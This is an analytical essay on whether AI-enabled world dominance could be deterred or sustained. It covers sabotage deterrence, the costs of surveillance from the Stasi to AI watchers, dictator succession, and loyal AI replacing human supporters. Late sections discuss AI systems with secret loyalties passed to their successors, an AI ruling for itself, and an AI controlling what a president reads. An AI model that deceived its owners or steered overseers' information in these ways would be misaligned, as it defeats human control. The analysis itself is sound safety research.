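Suppose a country values its position at 40 if no one wins the AI race, 5 if a rival gains permanent control, and 20 if it attacks the rival's AI programme and accepts the consequences. It does better by attacking if it thinks the rival's chance of winning is above 57%. If it instead expects the rival's control to last only a generation, and values that outcome at 25, attacking isn't worthwhile however likely the rival is to win. The belief that AI dominance would last can therefore cause a war even if the belief is false.

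Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope to use this fear to create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies openly, and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the great powers are already roughly in this situation, and suggest making it safer by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

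Sabotage avoids some of the difficulties of balancing, since one capable state can act alone. In the earlier example, a rival with 20% of the world's power could not defeat the leader, but it might be able to disable a few data centres. It would still risk retaliation, so each rival might wait for another to go first.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that governments could not be sure they would recognise the decisive moment or manage to destroy a dispersed programme, and that attacks might start a larger war. Peter Wildeford made similar points in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, so a state might attack too late or attack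 a project that was no threat.

Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage delays a determined effort but rarely ends it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed many more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on nuclear weapons. An AI developer could likewise respond by hiding its computers underground or spreading them among many sites.

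Even a short delay could matter, though, if the leader is only months ahead. Sabotage that set it back by six months would erase a four-month lead. The leader would therefore have reason to hide its progress, and its rivals would have reason to act on weak evidence. The leader could reduce the risk of sabotage by letting rivals inspect its work or promising them a share of the benefits, but they would find that promise hard to believe because nobody could punish the leader for breaking it once it was dominant.

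## What it costs to watch and police a world

A power that had disarmed every rival state would still have to stop new rivals from forming among the people it ruled. If this used up half of everything the world produced, the ruler would have little left for its other goals and might eventually fail to pay for it at all. The bill has four parts:

- observing, which means collecting what people say and do
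- interpreting, or working out which of it is a threat
- responding, with investigators, police and prisons
- the output lost because frightened people trust one another less and take fewer risks, and because the ruler bans useful things that are also dangerous

### Human watchers

East Germany built one of the densest surveillance networks in history. Its secret police, the Stasi, opened letters, tapped telephones and broke into homes. Above all, it used informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch count about 85,000 Stasi employees and 142,000 informers in the 1980s, or 0.5% and 0.84% of the population. The BStU, the German agency that took charge of the Stasi's files, gives higher figures for 1988: 91,015 employees and 189,000 informers.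 By that count, about one East German in 60 worked for the Stasi as an employee or informer.

At the Stasi's 1988 rate, a world of 8.2 billion people would need about 45 million full-time staff and 93 million informers. If each full-time employee cost $20,000 a year, the payroll would be $900 billion, or about 0.8% of world output, so salaries alone would not prevent surveillance on this scale.

Even with this money, the Stasi could watch only a small part of the population closely, because it had one employee for every 180 people. Many of those employees did other work; the total includes bodyguards, passport officers, a guard regiment and kitchen staff. According to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the number of employees grew by 122.9% between 1968 and 1982. The state still collapsed in 1989, when the Stasi was near its largest size. Western publications of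 the 1980s, which relied on intelligence services, greatly underestimated its staff at around 25,000.

Democracies also employ many people to enforce rules and protect property, work that the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call guard labour. In a 2014 essay for the New York Times, *One Nation Under Guard*, they counted 5.2 million Americans, about 3.4% of the labour force, who worked in 2011 as police officers, soldiers, private guards, prison and court officials or weapons makers. Their broader measure, which also includes workplace supervisors, was about a quarter of the labour force in 2002. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labour as occupations devoted to getting work out of other people, and find that its share rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

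The broad figures mostly reflect the cost of managing employees, which has little to do with preventing rebellion. They still matter because a ruler whose workers were loyal machines could do without most of these supervisors, so automation might free far more labour than surveillance took up.

### What surveillance does to an economy

The damage surveillance does to the people being watched may exceed the cost of running it. Lichter and colleagues measured this damage by comparing counties near the borders between East German districts. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, while the central government in Berlin decided almost everything else, so similar counties on either side of a border could have very different numbers of informers. They matched these numbers with a survey that followed East Germans for two decades after reunification in 1990.

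People from counties that the Stasi watched heavily trusted strangers less and were less interested in politics. Where the density of informers was higher by one standard deviation (a little over a third of the average density), residents later earned 84 euros less a month and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed (about five extra days a year). They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to become self-employed, according to ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per head, but the researchers later revised their work substantially.

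If the effect on income were proportional, a county with average surveillance would have lost about 230 euros a month per person compared with a county that had no informers. That would be 13% of a monthly income of 1,700 euros. A loss of that size across the world would be many times larger than the Stasi-style payroll. This is a rough extrapolation, because no county was free of informers and the study measured incomes only after the Stasi had gone.

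It is also unclear how much of the harm AI surveillance would repeat. Much of it came from betrayal. East Germans learned that a friend, a doctor or a pastor might be reporting on them, and people with little trust in others invested less in their own education. An AI that listened through a telephone wouldn't turn anyone's friends into spies, but it could listen to everybody at once, so people might have nowhere left to speak freely.

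A world ruler would not lose people to emigration, because they would have nowhere else to go. East Germany lost about 2.7 million people this way between 1949 and 1961, when it built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

### Strength and distance

Police and soldiers also have to reach the people they are meant to control. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a state gets weaker the farther from home it has to fight, a decline he called the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state has a strength of 100 at home and loses 10 for every 1,000 kilometres. It can overpower a province with a strength of 40 at a distance of 5,000 kilometres, where it still has 50, but not at 7,000 kilometres, where it has 30.

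A state can reduce the effect by keeping forces near the places where it expects trouble. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding thought it made more sense for the United States to station troops in Europe than to add to its nuclear arsenal. By 1965 he was writing about the enormous increase in the range of missiles, which lets a state do damage far from home. But a state that can destroy a distant city with missiles can't use them to find a small group of people there who are planning a revolt.

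Automated police might almost eliminate the decline in a ruler's power with distance on Earth. A ruler could build the machines in every province, and orders from the capital would arrive in a fraction of a second. Past rulers could also station troops in distant provinces, but they had to worry that the local commander would rebel. Whether machines would remove that worry depends on their loyalty, a separate problem from cost.

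### One AI watcher for each person

In their Forethought essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a dominant institution that assigns a loyal AI to watch every person around the clock. They think the institution could afford this, though it would be far more surveillance than it needed. They start from the 2022 price of renting eight A100s, then leading AI chips, which was about $10 an hour. They estimate that eight of these chips probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain.

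At that price, watching 8.2 billion people for all 8,760 hours of the year would cost about $718 trillion, roughly six times world output. The system would also need 66 billion A100s, which at 400 watts each would use more than seven times as much electricity as the world now generates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that there were only enough chips in 2022 to run a few million such watchers.

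The price would have to fall about 600-fold, to 1.6 cents an hour, for the bill to equal 1% of world output. The essay reports that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

| If the price of a watcher falls | Time until the bill is 1% of today's world output |
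|---|---|
| 6-fold per decade | 36 years |
| 300-fold per decade | 11 years |
| 13-fold per year | 2.5 years |

The last row probably makes watching people look too easy. Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which falls when chips get cheaper, but also when developers get the same answers from a smaller model. The savings from smaller models help only if a watcher needs a certain level of skill, rather than as much computing as a brain. Benchmarks also consist of separate questions, while a watcher would have to follow hours of video and remember what the same person did months ago.

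If AGI made the world ten times richer, the price would need to fall only 60-fold. The ruler could also assign each watcher to many people, since most people spend most of the day asleep or doing nothing of interest. One watcher for every hundred people would cost $7.2 trillion a year even at the 2022 price, about 6% of world output. So Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are probably right that a ruler with AGI could afford to watch every human, although nobody could when they wrote.

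Watching other AIs is harder. If the ruler let people run AIs that it had not made loyal, cheaper chips would make watchers cheaper but would also let people run more of these AIs. If each one needed a watcher of its own size, the ruler would have to spend as much on watching them as everyone else spent on running them, however cheap chips became. A watcher might also fail to understand what a more capable AI was doing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest that the ruler might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by banning anything better than its own systems.

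### Bostrom's estimate

Most of these costs come from interpreting the recordings, because recording is already cheap. A year of continuous telephone-quality audio takes up about 63 gigabytes, which costs just over $1 to store if disks cost $20 a terabyte. A year of low-quality video would take up about 4 terabytes and cost around $80 to store, and the system could delete nearly all of it after a few days.

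In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom estimated the cost of a complete system, though one meant to prevent catastrophes rather than to keep a ruler in power. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If some future invention is like that, he argues, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless preventive policing or global governance is much stronger than it is now.

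Among other measures, Bostrom considers a "freedom tag" that everybody would have to wear. It would transmit encrypted video and audio. Software would look for signs of forbidden activity and alert human officers, who could question the wearer or send someone to investigate. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* gives his figures as $140 for each tag and less than 1% of world output for the whole population. Bostrom meant $140 as a yearly price per person that the technology might reach, covering the whole system and not just the device.

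At that price, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.1 trillion. This was about 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates, so Bostrom's "less than 1%" is correct only if output is adjusted for local prices. The estimate also assumes that people keep their tags on, that networks everywhere can carry the video, and that the software rarely needs human help.

A watcher at 1.6 cents an hour would also cost $140 a year. The figures match because $140 is roughly 1% of world output per person. Both are targets for how cheap surveillance would have to become, not evidence of what it will actually cost.

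If Bostrom is right about the danger, any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to pay most of this expense whether or not it had a single ruler, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out. Most of it might therefore not count as a cost of dominance.

### Eight million false alarms

A ruler who could watch everyone would still have to identify the plotters. Suppose one person in ten million is seriously plotting against a world ruler, or 820 people in a population of 8.2 billion. A detector with 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people, would wrongly flag about 8 million. Even if it also caught every plotter, only one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

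This ratio worsens as plotters become rarer. One objection to Bostrom's argument, raised in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, surveillance is less necessary, but the few who do are also harder to identify.

The cost of dealing with the alarms depends on how often they occur. If the detector flagged 8 million innocent people a year and each case took a week of work, the ruler would need about 180,000 investigators, far fewer than a worldwide Stasi would need. But if it flagged 8 million people every day, the ruler would need more than 60 million. AI could do much of this work, and the cost would depend on the same hourly rates as before.

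If a second test were equally good and made its mistakes independently of the first, only about 8,000 innocent people would fail both. But real tests tend to be wrong about the same people. A novelist writing about an assassination might look suspicious in her searches, purchases and conversations, so checking all three would not clear her.

The ruler also gets several chances to catch a real conspiracy. Overthrowing a government takes many steps, such as recruiting people, finding money and obtaining weapons. If each of ten steps had a 30% chance of detection, fewer than 3% of plots would get through all ten. The system is therefore much better at stopping a large conspiracy than at stopping a lone person who can make a weapon in an afternoon.

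A brutal ruler could skip the investigations and punish everyone the detector flagged. But many of the 8 million would have families and friends who knew they were innocent. If one in a thousand of those punished had a relative who began plotting against the ruler as a result, there would be about 8,000 new plotters, ten times as many as before.

### AI surveillance in China

The best evidence on whether such systems work comes from China, where local governments have bought large amounts of facial-recognition technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of these purchases with data on more than 9,000 incidents of unrest. It found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area. Later, when conditions such as good weather would normally have encouraged protests, places that had bought more had less unrest.

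The companies that won the surveillance contracts went on to develop more software for both government and private customers, and became more likely to export. Surveillance can therefore pay back part of its cost, at least for the industry that supplies it. In East Germany, by contrast, heavier surveillance was associated with less enterprise. Both could be true, because surveillance can help the companies that supply it while making the people being watched more cautious.

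The study is about protests in streets and squares, which cameras can easily record. It provides little evidence about whether AI can detect a plot among generals. China also had a strong police force and extensive censorship before it bought the technology. The study does show that imperfect AI can be useful to a government, since a camera can discourage people from joining a crowd even if it often misidentifies them.

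In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data AI needs to detect dissent. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and censors remove much of what they do say. An AI trained on the remaining text sees few examples of real dissent, so it gets worse at recognising it. Using data from Chinese censorship, Yang finds that more repression makes the AI less accurate. Its performance suffers most in a crisis, when people suddenly start saying what they believe and the ruler most needs the AI to work.

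Suppose 10% of people oppose the government, but only one opponent in a hundred dares to write anything critical. The AI would learn what opposition looks like from 0.1% of the population, and those people would be unusually brave or careless. The other opponents would look like supporters until they stopped hiding their views.

Yang finds that data from freer societies can partly fix the problem, because people there criticise governments openly. A hegemon could keep collecting such data from abroad. A singleton would have no free societies outside its control, so it would have to rely on old records or let some of its own people speak freely. Its AI might also learn from private conversations, but people under universal surveillance would learn not to say what they thought even in private.

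More capable AI could weaken Yang's objection. A model that understands people well might infer discontent from rising prices and how people spend their time, without examples of open dissent. It would still need some way to check whether it was right. If people hide their opinions successfully, the ruler can't easily tell whether an AI that finds no opposition is correct or has missed it.

### Guarding only what is dangerous

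A ruler doesn't have to know everyone's opinions if nobody can act on them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would probably need to control only two things. One is access to weapons or technology that could threaten it, and the other is travel to parts of space it does not govern, where emigrants could build a rival civilisation. They say it might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its own AIs, but they consider this unlikely.

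This would mean guarding weapons stores, chip factories, large data centres, biological laboratories and launch sites. The saving would be very large. At the 2022 price, a round-the-clock AI watcher would cost $87,600 a year, so 1% of world output would pay for about 13 million of them. That might be enough to watch everyone who works at these sites, even if prices did not fall.

In Bostrom's example, a government could make such guarding easier by requiring laboratories to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of buying their own machines to make it. Inspectors would then have to watch a handful of companies rather than thousands of laboratories. But researchers would wait longer for their DNA and might have to give up some experiments.

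Inspection works only while dangerous things are hard to make. Uranium enrichment needs large, specialised plants, so inspectors have something to look for. To find Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery, they would have to search every home. Even AI chips, which come from a few advanced factories, have been smuggled into China.

AI itself may become harder to police over time. The software improvements that make watchers cheaper also reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous AI. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. After five years it would take about 400, which could fit in an ordinary building. The ruler would then have to watch many more sites, ban research on better software, or stay so far ahead that an AI built on 400 chips could not threaten it.

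Bans of this kind fall under the fourth cost, lost economic growth. If a ruler stopped research that would have made the economy grow by 3% a year instead of 2%, output after a century would be about 62% lower than without the ban. No estimate of the cost of cameras or police includes this loss, but a ruler without rivals might be willing to accept it.

### People who do not want to rebel

Preventing rebellion takes the fewest resources when the people being ruled have no wish to rebel. Governments have long tried to bring this about through schools, propaganda and prosperity. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that AGI could make such efforts far more reliable. Most of the beings people create after AGI will probably be AIs, whose preferences their designers can choose. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose children's preferences too.

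MacAskill therefore expects that the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would sincerely support it, because someone would have designed them to. A ruler certain that they would never rebel would not have to watch them. Some people might even do this to themselves. He imagines political extremists who use future technology to make their loyalty to a party permanent, as proof of their devotion.

Such a population would also avoid most of the damage the Stasi did, since people who support the government have no reason to fear informers. But a new ruler would start with billions of people whom nobody had designed. It would need to watch or disarm them for as long as they lived, which might be many more decades, or indefinitely if AGI ended ageing.

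The condition of certainty is also hard to meet. A design that worked on 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000 exceptions, a thousand times as many as the plotters in the earlier example. The ruler would have to find them among people who all claimed to be loyal, and would also have to trust the designers.

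## Rulers, supporters and succession

A ruler who monitors the public still has to worry about the people who do the monitoring. No one can guard a palace, collect taxes, run power stations and arrest rebels alone, so every human ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who might one day refuse orders. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, and, as Milan Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

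### Keeping supporters loyal

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain how rulers keep the support they need. They define the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must have to stay in office. A leader survives by giving coalition members more than a rival could credibly promise them, and falls if too many defect.

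For example, a dictator might need the support of ten of the army's 100 officers and pay each of the ten 20 a year. A rival offers them 50, but the rival would also need only ten officers and could pick any of the 100. A defector would therefore have a 10% chance of keeping a place, so the offer is worth 5 on average. If there were only 15 officers to pick from, the chance would be two in three and the offer would be worth about 33, so the dictator would have to pay more.

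Dictators do best with a small coalition whose members they can easily replace from a large pool. A democratic leader needs millions of supporters, and money split that many ways buys little loyalty, so it makes more sense to spend it on roads and schools that everyone can use.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, agree that this group is central but think its size matters less than who is in it and whether they can restrain the leader. A general who answers to other generals differs from a strongman, even if both depend on the same number of people. They also point out that the theory can't explain changes of regime, because it treats the sizes of the two groups as fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) later addressed such changes in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, arguing that leaders liberalise when the public is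 the greater threat and concentrate power when insiders are. They estimate both threats partly from the leader's health, because a dying ruler can't credibly promise future payments.

### How dictators lose power

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. The cause is clear in 303 of the cases.

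| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders came from the dictator's inner circle, the government, or the police and armed forces. Svolik thinks they turn on dictators so often because no outside authority can enforce a deal between a dictator and his allies. If the dictator takes more than his share, his allies can only threaten to overthrow him, and he may doubt that they will risk it.

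Say the dictator takes over a ministry worth 5 to his allies. A rebellion would have an 80% chance of success, but the allies would lose 50 if it failed. The expected loss from rebelling is 10, so they let him have the ministry. After ten such steps they have lost 50, and by then he may be too strong to remove.

Most dictators never become what Svolik calls established autocrats, rulers with so much power that their own allies rarely bring them down. Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at leaders since the Cold War who had been in power for at least twenty years. Of these, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and only 10% to coups. Among those who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office.

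### Regimes that outlive their leader

Removing a dictator often leaves the same group in charge. Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group can supply its leaders and who influences them. Iran's monarchy and the clerical government that replaced it in 1979 therefore count as two regimes, but the clerical regime continued when Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini in 1989.

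Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Geddes and colleagues put the yearly chance of failure in monarchies at about 5% for leaders and 2% for regimes. In dictatorships centred on one person, leaders and regimes failed at similar rates.

A leader's natural death is usually even less disruptive. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office from 1946 to 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when leaders left office in other ways. Senior officials had supported the old leader until the end, and they could lose their privileges if they fought over the succession.

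The exceptions were mostly regimes built around one person. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, likewise find that a regime crisis is especially likely after the death of a dictator who had concentrated power in his own hands. So a ruler who weakens every institution that might threaten him also makes his regime less likely to outlive him.

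Naming an heir in advance might help, but it gives the heir a chance to take over early, so most autocrats don't name one. In 2019 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, handed his office to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies.

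### Caplan on succession and comparison

The figures on regimes don't show whether new leaders kept the old leader's goals. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, but within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping was dismantling much of Mao's economic system. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks successions like this explain why totalitarianism, in which the state tries to control nearly every part of life, has not lasted.

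Caplan argued in a 2008 book chapter, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, that past totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them, as in the Second World War, or because new leaders relaxed their control. He later suggested on Econlib that the founders are the worst because revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in the cause, while their successors rose to power in other ways.

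The successors could also compare their country with others. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A totalitarian state could try to keep its future leaders from learning about the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma in extracts from the chapter on Econlib (2005).

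A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no freer country for its officials to envy. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession as the main technological danger. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (Econlib 2008).

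The argument relies on very few cases. Caplan himself thinks China was amazingly lucky to get Deng instead of another Maoist. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and remains totalitarian, although South Korea is far richer. Successors can also have reasons to relax control even without foreign examples. Khrushchev and his colleagues had seen Stalin kill many senior communists, and ending the purges made their own lives safer. The heirs of a world dictator might want the same protection.

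### If dictators did not age

Medicine that stopped ageing would delay succession. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, described his estimate of the delay in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used data on political leaders to model how age affects their risk of losing power, then calculated what would happen if they didn't age. Authoritarian leaders ruled for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would have ruled for only about four years longer, because people around them removed most of them long before old age could.

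Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set this estimate against Caplan's argument in their Forethought essay. Caplan himself is much more alarmed by the prospect of rulers who don't age. Wiblin and Harris report that he gave an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018.

Both could be right, because Sandberg's figure is an average and Stalin was unusual. Suppose that 95 of 100 dictators rule for 11 years on average before being overthrown, while the other five rule for 31 years and die of old age. The average is 12 years. If ending ageing let those five rule for 111 years but made no difference to the other 95, the average would rise by only four years.

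Caplan writes in his lecture notes that most dictators would risk a coup if they ignored everyone else. He thinks only a few regimes, such as Stalin's and North Korea's, have come close to one-man rule. Sandberg's average mostly reflects the dictators who would face that risk.

Caplan's 80% figure implies that an ageless Stalin would have had about a 0.34% chance of losing power each year, compared with roughly 8% for a dictator who can expect to rule for 12 years. Even at that lower rate, he would have had only a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years.

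The figure may also be too optimistic about Stalin's chances. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, 40% of long-serving personal dictators died in office. If ending ageing prevented all those deaths and the other dangers stayed the same, such rulers would stay in power about two-thirds longer from that point on. Revolts and civil wars would still remove most of them within decades.

Ageing may matter more for today's dictators than for earlier ones. According to Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average age has stayed around 55.

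Past data also can't show how people would behave if they knew the ruler would never age. Supporters would have more reason to believe the ruler's promises of future rewards, but rivals could no longer wait for the ruler to die naturally. *Alternation through Death* notes that the two oldest Soviet leaders, Andropov and Chernenko, had short, peaceful tenures that ended in natural death. Under an ageless ruler, a minister who wanted the top job would have to launch a coup or give up on it.

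A ruler who did not age could still change their views, and a totalitarian system could survive a coup if the new leader shared the old one's goals. How long one person rules is therefore an imperfect guide to how long the system will last.

### If the supporters are machines

AI could remove the need for human supporters altogether. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could use loyal AI systems to seize power. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson explains why human consent matters. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. If a president demanded mass surveillance, officials could question its legality or carry out the order very slowly. But developers could program AI systems to obey completely, and a leader could then command huge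 numbers of them with no one in between who might refuse.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish rebellions that essential supporters start or allow from those that succeed even though the supporters stay loyal. If loyal AI did the supporters' work, the first kind would become impossible, and the second would require rebels strong enough to defeat the ruler's machines.

Svolik's figures give a rough idea of how much loyal machines could help a dictator. Suppose a dictator has an 8% yearly risk of removal, divided among causes as in the table. If the machines prevented every coup, put down every uprising and let the dictator ignore public pressure, the risk would fall to about 1%. For a dictator who ruled the whole world, foreign intervention would disappear too, leaving about 0.5% from assassination. This is the best case for the ruler, because it assumes the machines never fail and create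 no new dangers.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy. Throughout history, the owners of capital have needed workers, and states have needed people to produce goods and fight wars, which has given ordinary people leverage. After the industrial revolution, for example, advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public education to stave off socialist revolution.

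If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, elites would have a motive to undo such reforms and no self-interested reason to pay everyone a basic income. A general strike is a serious threat if human workers produce 80% of a country's output, but a government could ignore one if they produced 2%.

Carvalho presents this scenario as unlikely but catastrophic. It assumes that elites care mainly about their own interests and that voters don't stop them first. People who expect to lose their economic leverage could use their votes to secure a share of AI's profits while elections still matter.

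### Whom the ruler would still need

A dictator with a robot army would still depend on the people who make its chips, write its software and keep its data centres running. In the scenario that Carvalho explores, AI companies could cut a whole country off from AI it relies on, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. A president who replaced a million soldiers with one company's robots might face a greater threat from the company's chief executive than from any general.

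In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would be much smaller, but each member could be harder to replace. Suppose ten engineers could each shut down the army, and each independently had a 1% chance a year of turning against the ruler. The chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 9.6%, higher than the average dictator's risk of losing power. The ruler could reduce this risk by requiring several engineers to approve any change.

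This dependence could end once AI systems built and maintained one another, but whoever designed the early systems might still have influence. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve its official owner but serves somebody else. If such an AI helped to build its successors, it might give them the same loyalty, so a ruler's army could obey one of the human engineers even after the ruler had dismissed them all.

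The ruler would also have to trust machines that might be very hard to understand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans, but they suspect that AI could eventually become more reliable. Developers could test it more thoroughly than any ruler can test a general, using many simulated situations, including staged opportunities for betrayal. They might also learn to read its thoughts.

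But a dictator who couldn't interpret the test results would have to trust the experts who ran the tests, or another AI. Mistakes could also be more dangerous than with human supporters, because a fault in one AI model could affect every robot that used it, whereas a disloyal general has to recruit other officers, any of whom might report the plot.

Human supporters would also keep their power until the machines were ready. Officers who expected robots to replace them would have a reason to launch a coup while they still commanded troops. Like the established autocrats in Svolik's account, a careful ruler might move gradually, automating supplies one year, border patrols the next and the palace guard last, so that no single step seemed worth a rebellion.

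### Ruling through AI and ruling as an AI

A human who ruled through obedient AI could change course or be assassinated, and would eventually die unless medicine ended ageing. The AI would need instructions about whom to obey after the ruler's death. If it obeyed the next person to hold the office, that person could abandon the old ruler's policies, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. If it kept enforcing the dead ruler's wishes and took orders from nobody, the AI would be in charge.

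An AI that ruled for itself would not age. It could keep copies in many places, so destroying one computer would achieve little. It might need human workers at first, but not once robots could run the mines, factories and power stations. It would therefore avoid the problems of supporters and succession that have ended most human dictatorships, though its values could still drift.

It could be hard to tell whether a human or an AI ruled a country. A president might rely on AI for every report and recommendation, and approve whatever it proposed. One test is whether the machines would obey a president who rejected the AI's advice. But an AI that controlled everything the president read could make sure the president never rejected it.

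## Whether an AI ruler could stay united and keep its goals

An AI that ruled the world would probably run as a very large number of copies, and the copies in charge would have to direct the rest. Large human organisations have always struggled with this. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that "control loss" limits how big a firm can get.

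### How orders get lost

In Williamson's model, orders pass down from level to level, and the people at each level carry out only a fraction *a* of what their superior intended. After *n* levels, *a*^*n* of the original intention is left. With eight levels, only 43% is left if each level passes on 90%, compared with over 99% if each passes on 99.9%.

Eight levels are enough to direct 100 million workers if every manager has ten subordinates. With a hundred subordinates each, four levels would be enough, and 66% of an order would get through if each level still passed on 90%. But managers would have less time for each subordinate, so more of every order may go wrong. Growth eventually stops being profitable. At 90%, with ten subordinates per manager, an extra level gives the firm ten times as many workers but only nine times as much useful work, and the firm also has to pay more managers.

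People don't have to be disloyal for this to happen. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes how Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Reports going up the hierarchy degrade too, and the person at the top has time only for summaries.

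An AI ruler could avoid most of what is lost when orders pass down through levels of command, because a computer can send exactly the same order directly to a billion copies at once. Passing reports up is harder, because somebody still has to condense what a billion copies have seen into something that the copies in charge can consider.

### Copies that want the same thing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AGI could remove most of what now stops companies from growing. Big companies already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number, because they want different things. Employees hide their mistakes, compete for promotion and negotiate over budgets, so the company has to pay for auditors, bonuses and meetings. If all the workers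 were AGIs that wanted only what the chief executive wanted, nearly all of these costs would disappear.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai sees no reason, considering efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not control the entire economy. Dai also predicts that some countries may put all their productive resources under a single AGI and outcompete countries that refuse.

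The argument covers only the problems that come from conflicting aims. Williamson's control loss also comes from garbled and missing information, which would remain even if everyone had the same aims. Easy coordination doesn't determine which power becomes dominant, either. If every major power had equally good AI, each could reorganise its economy in this way, and the largest might stay the largest.

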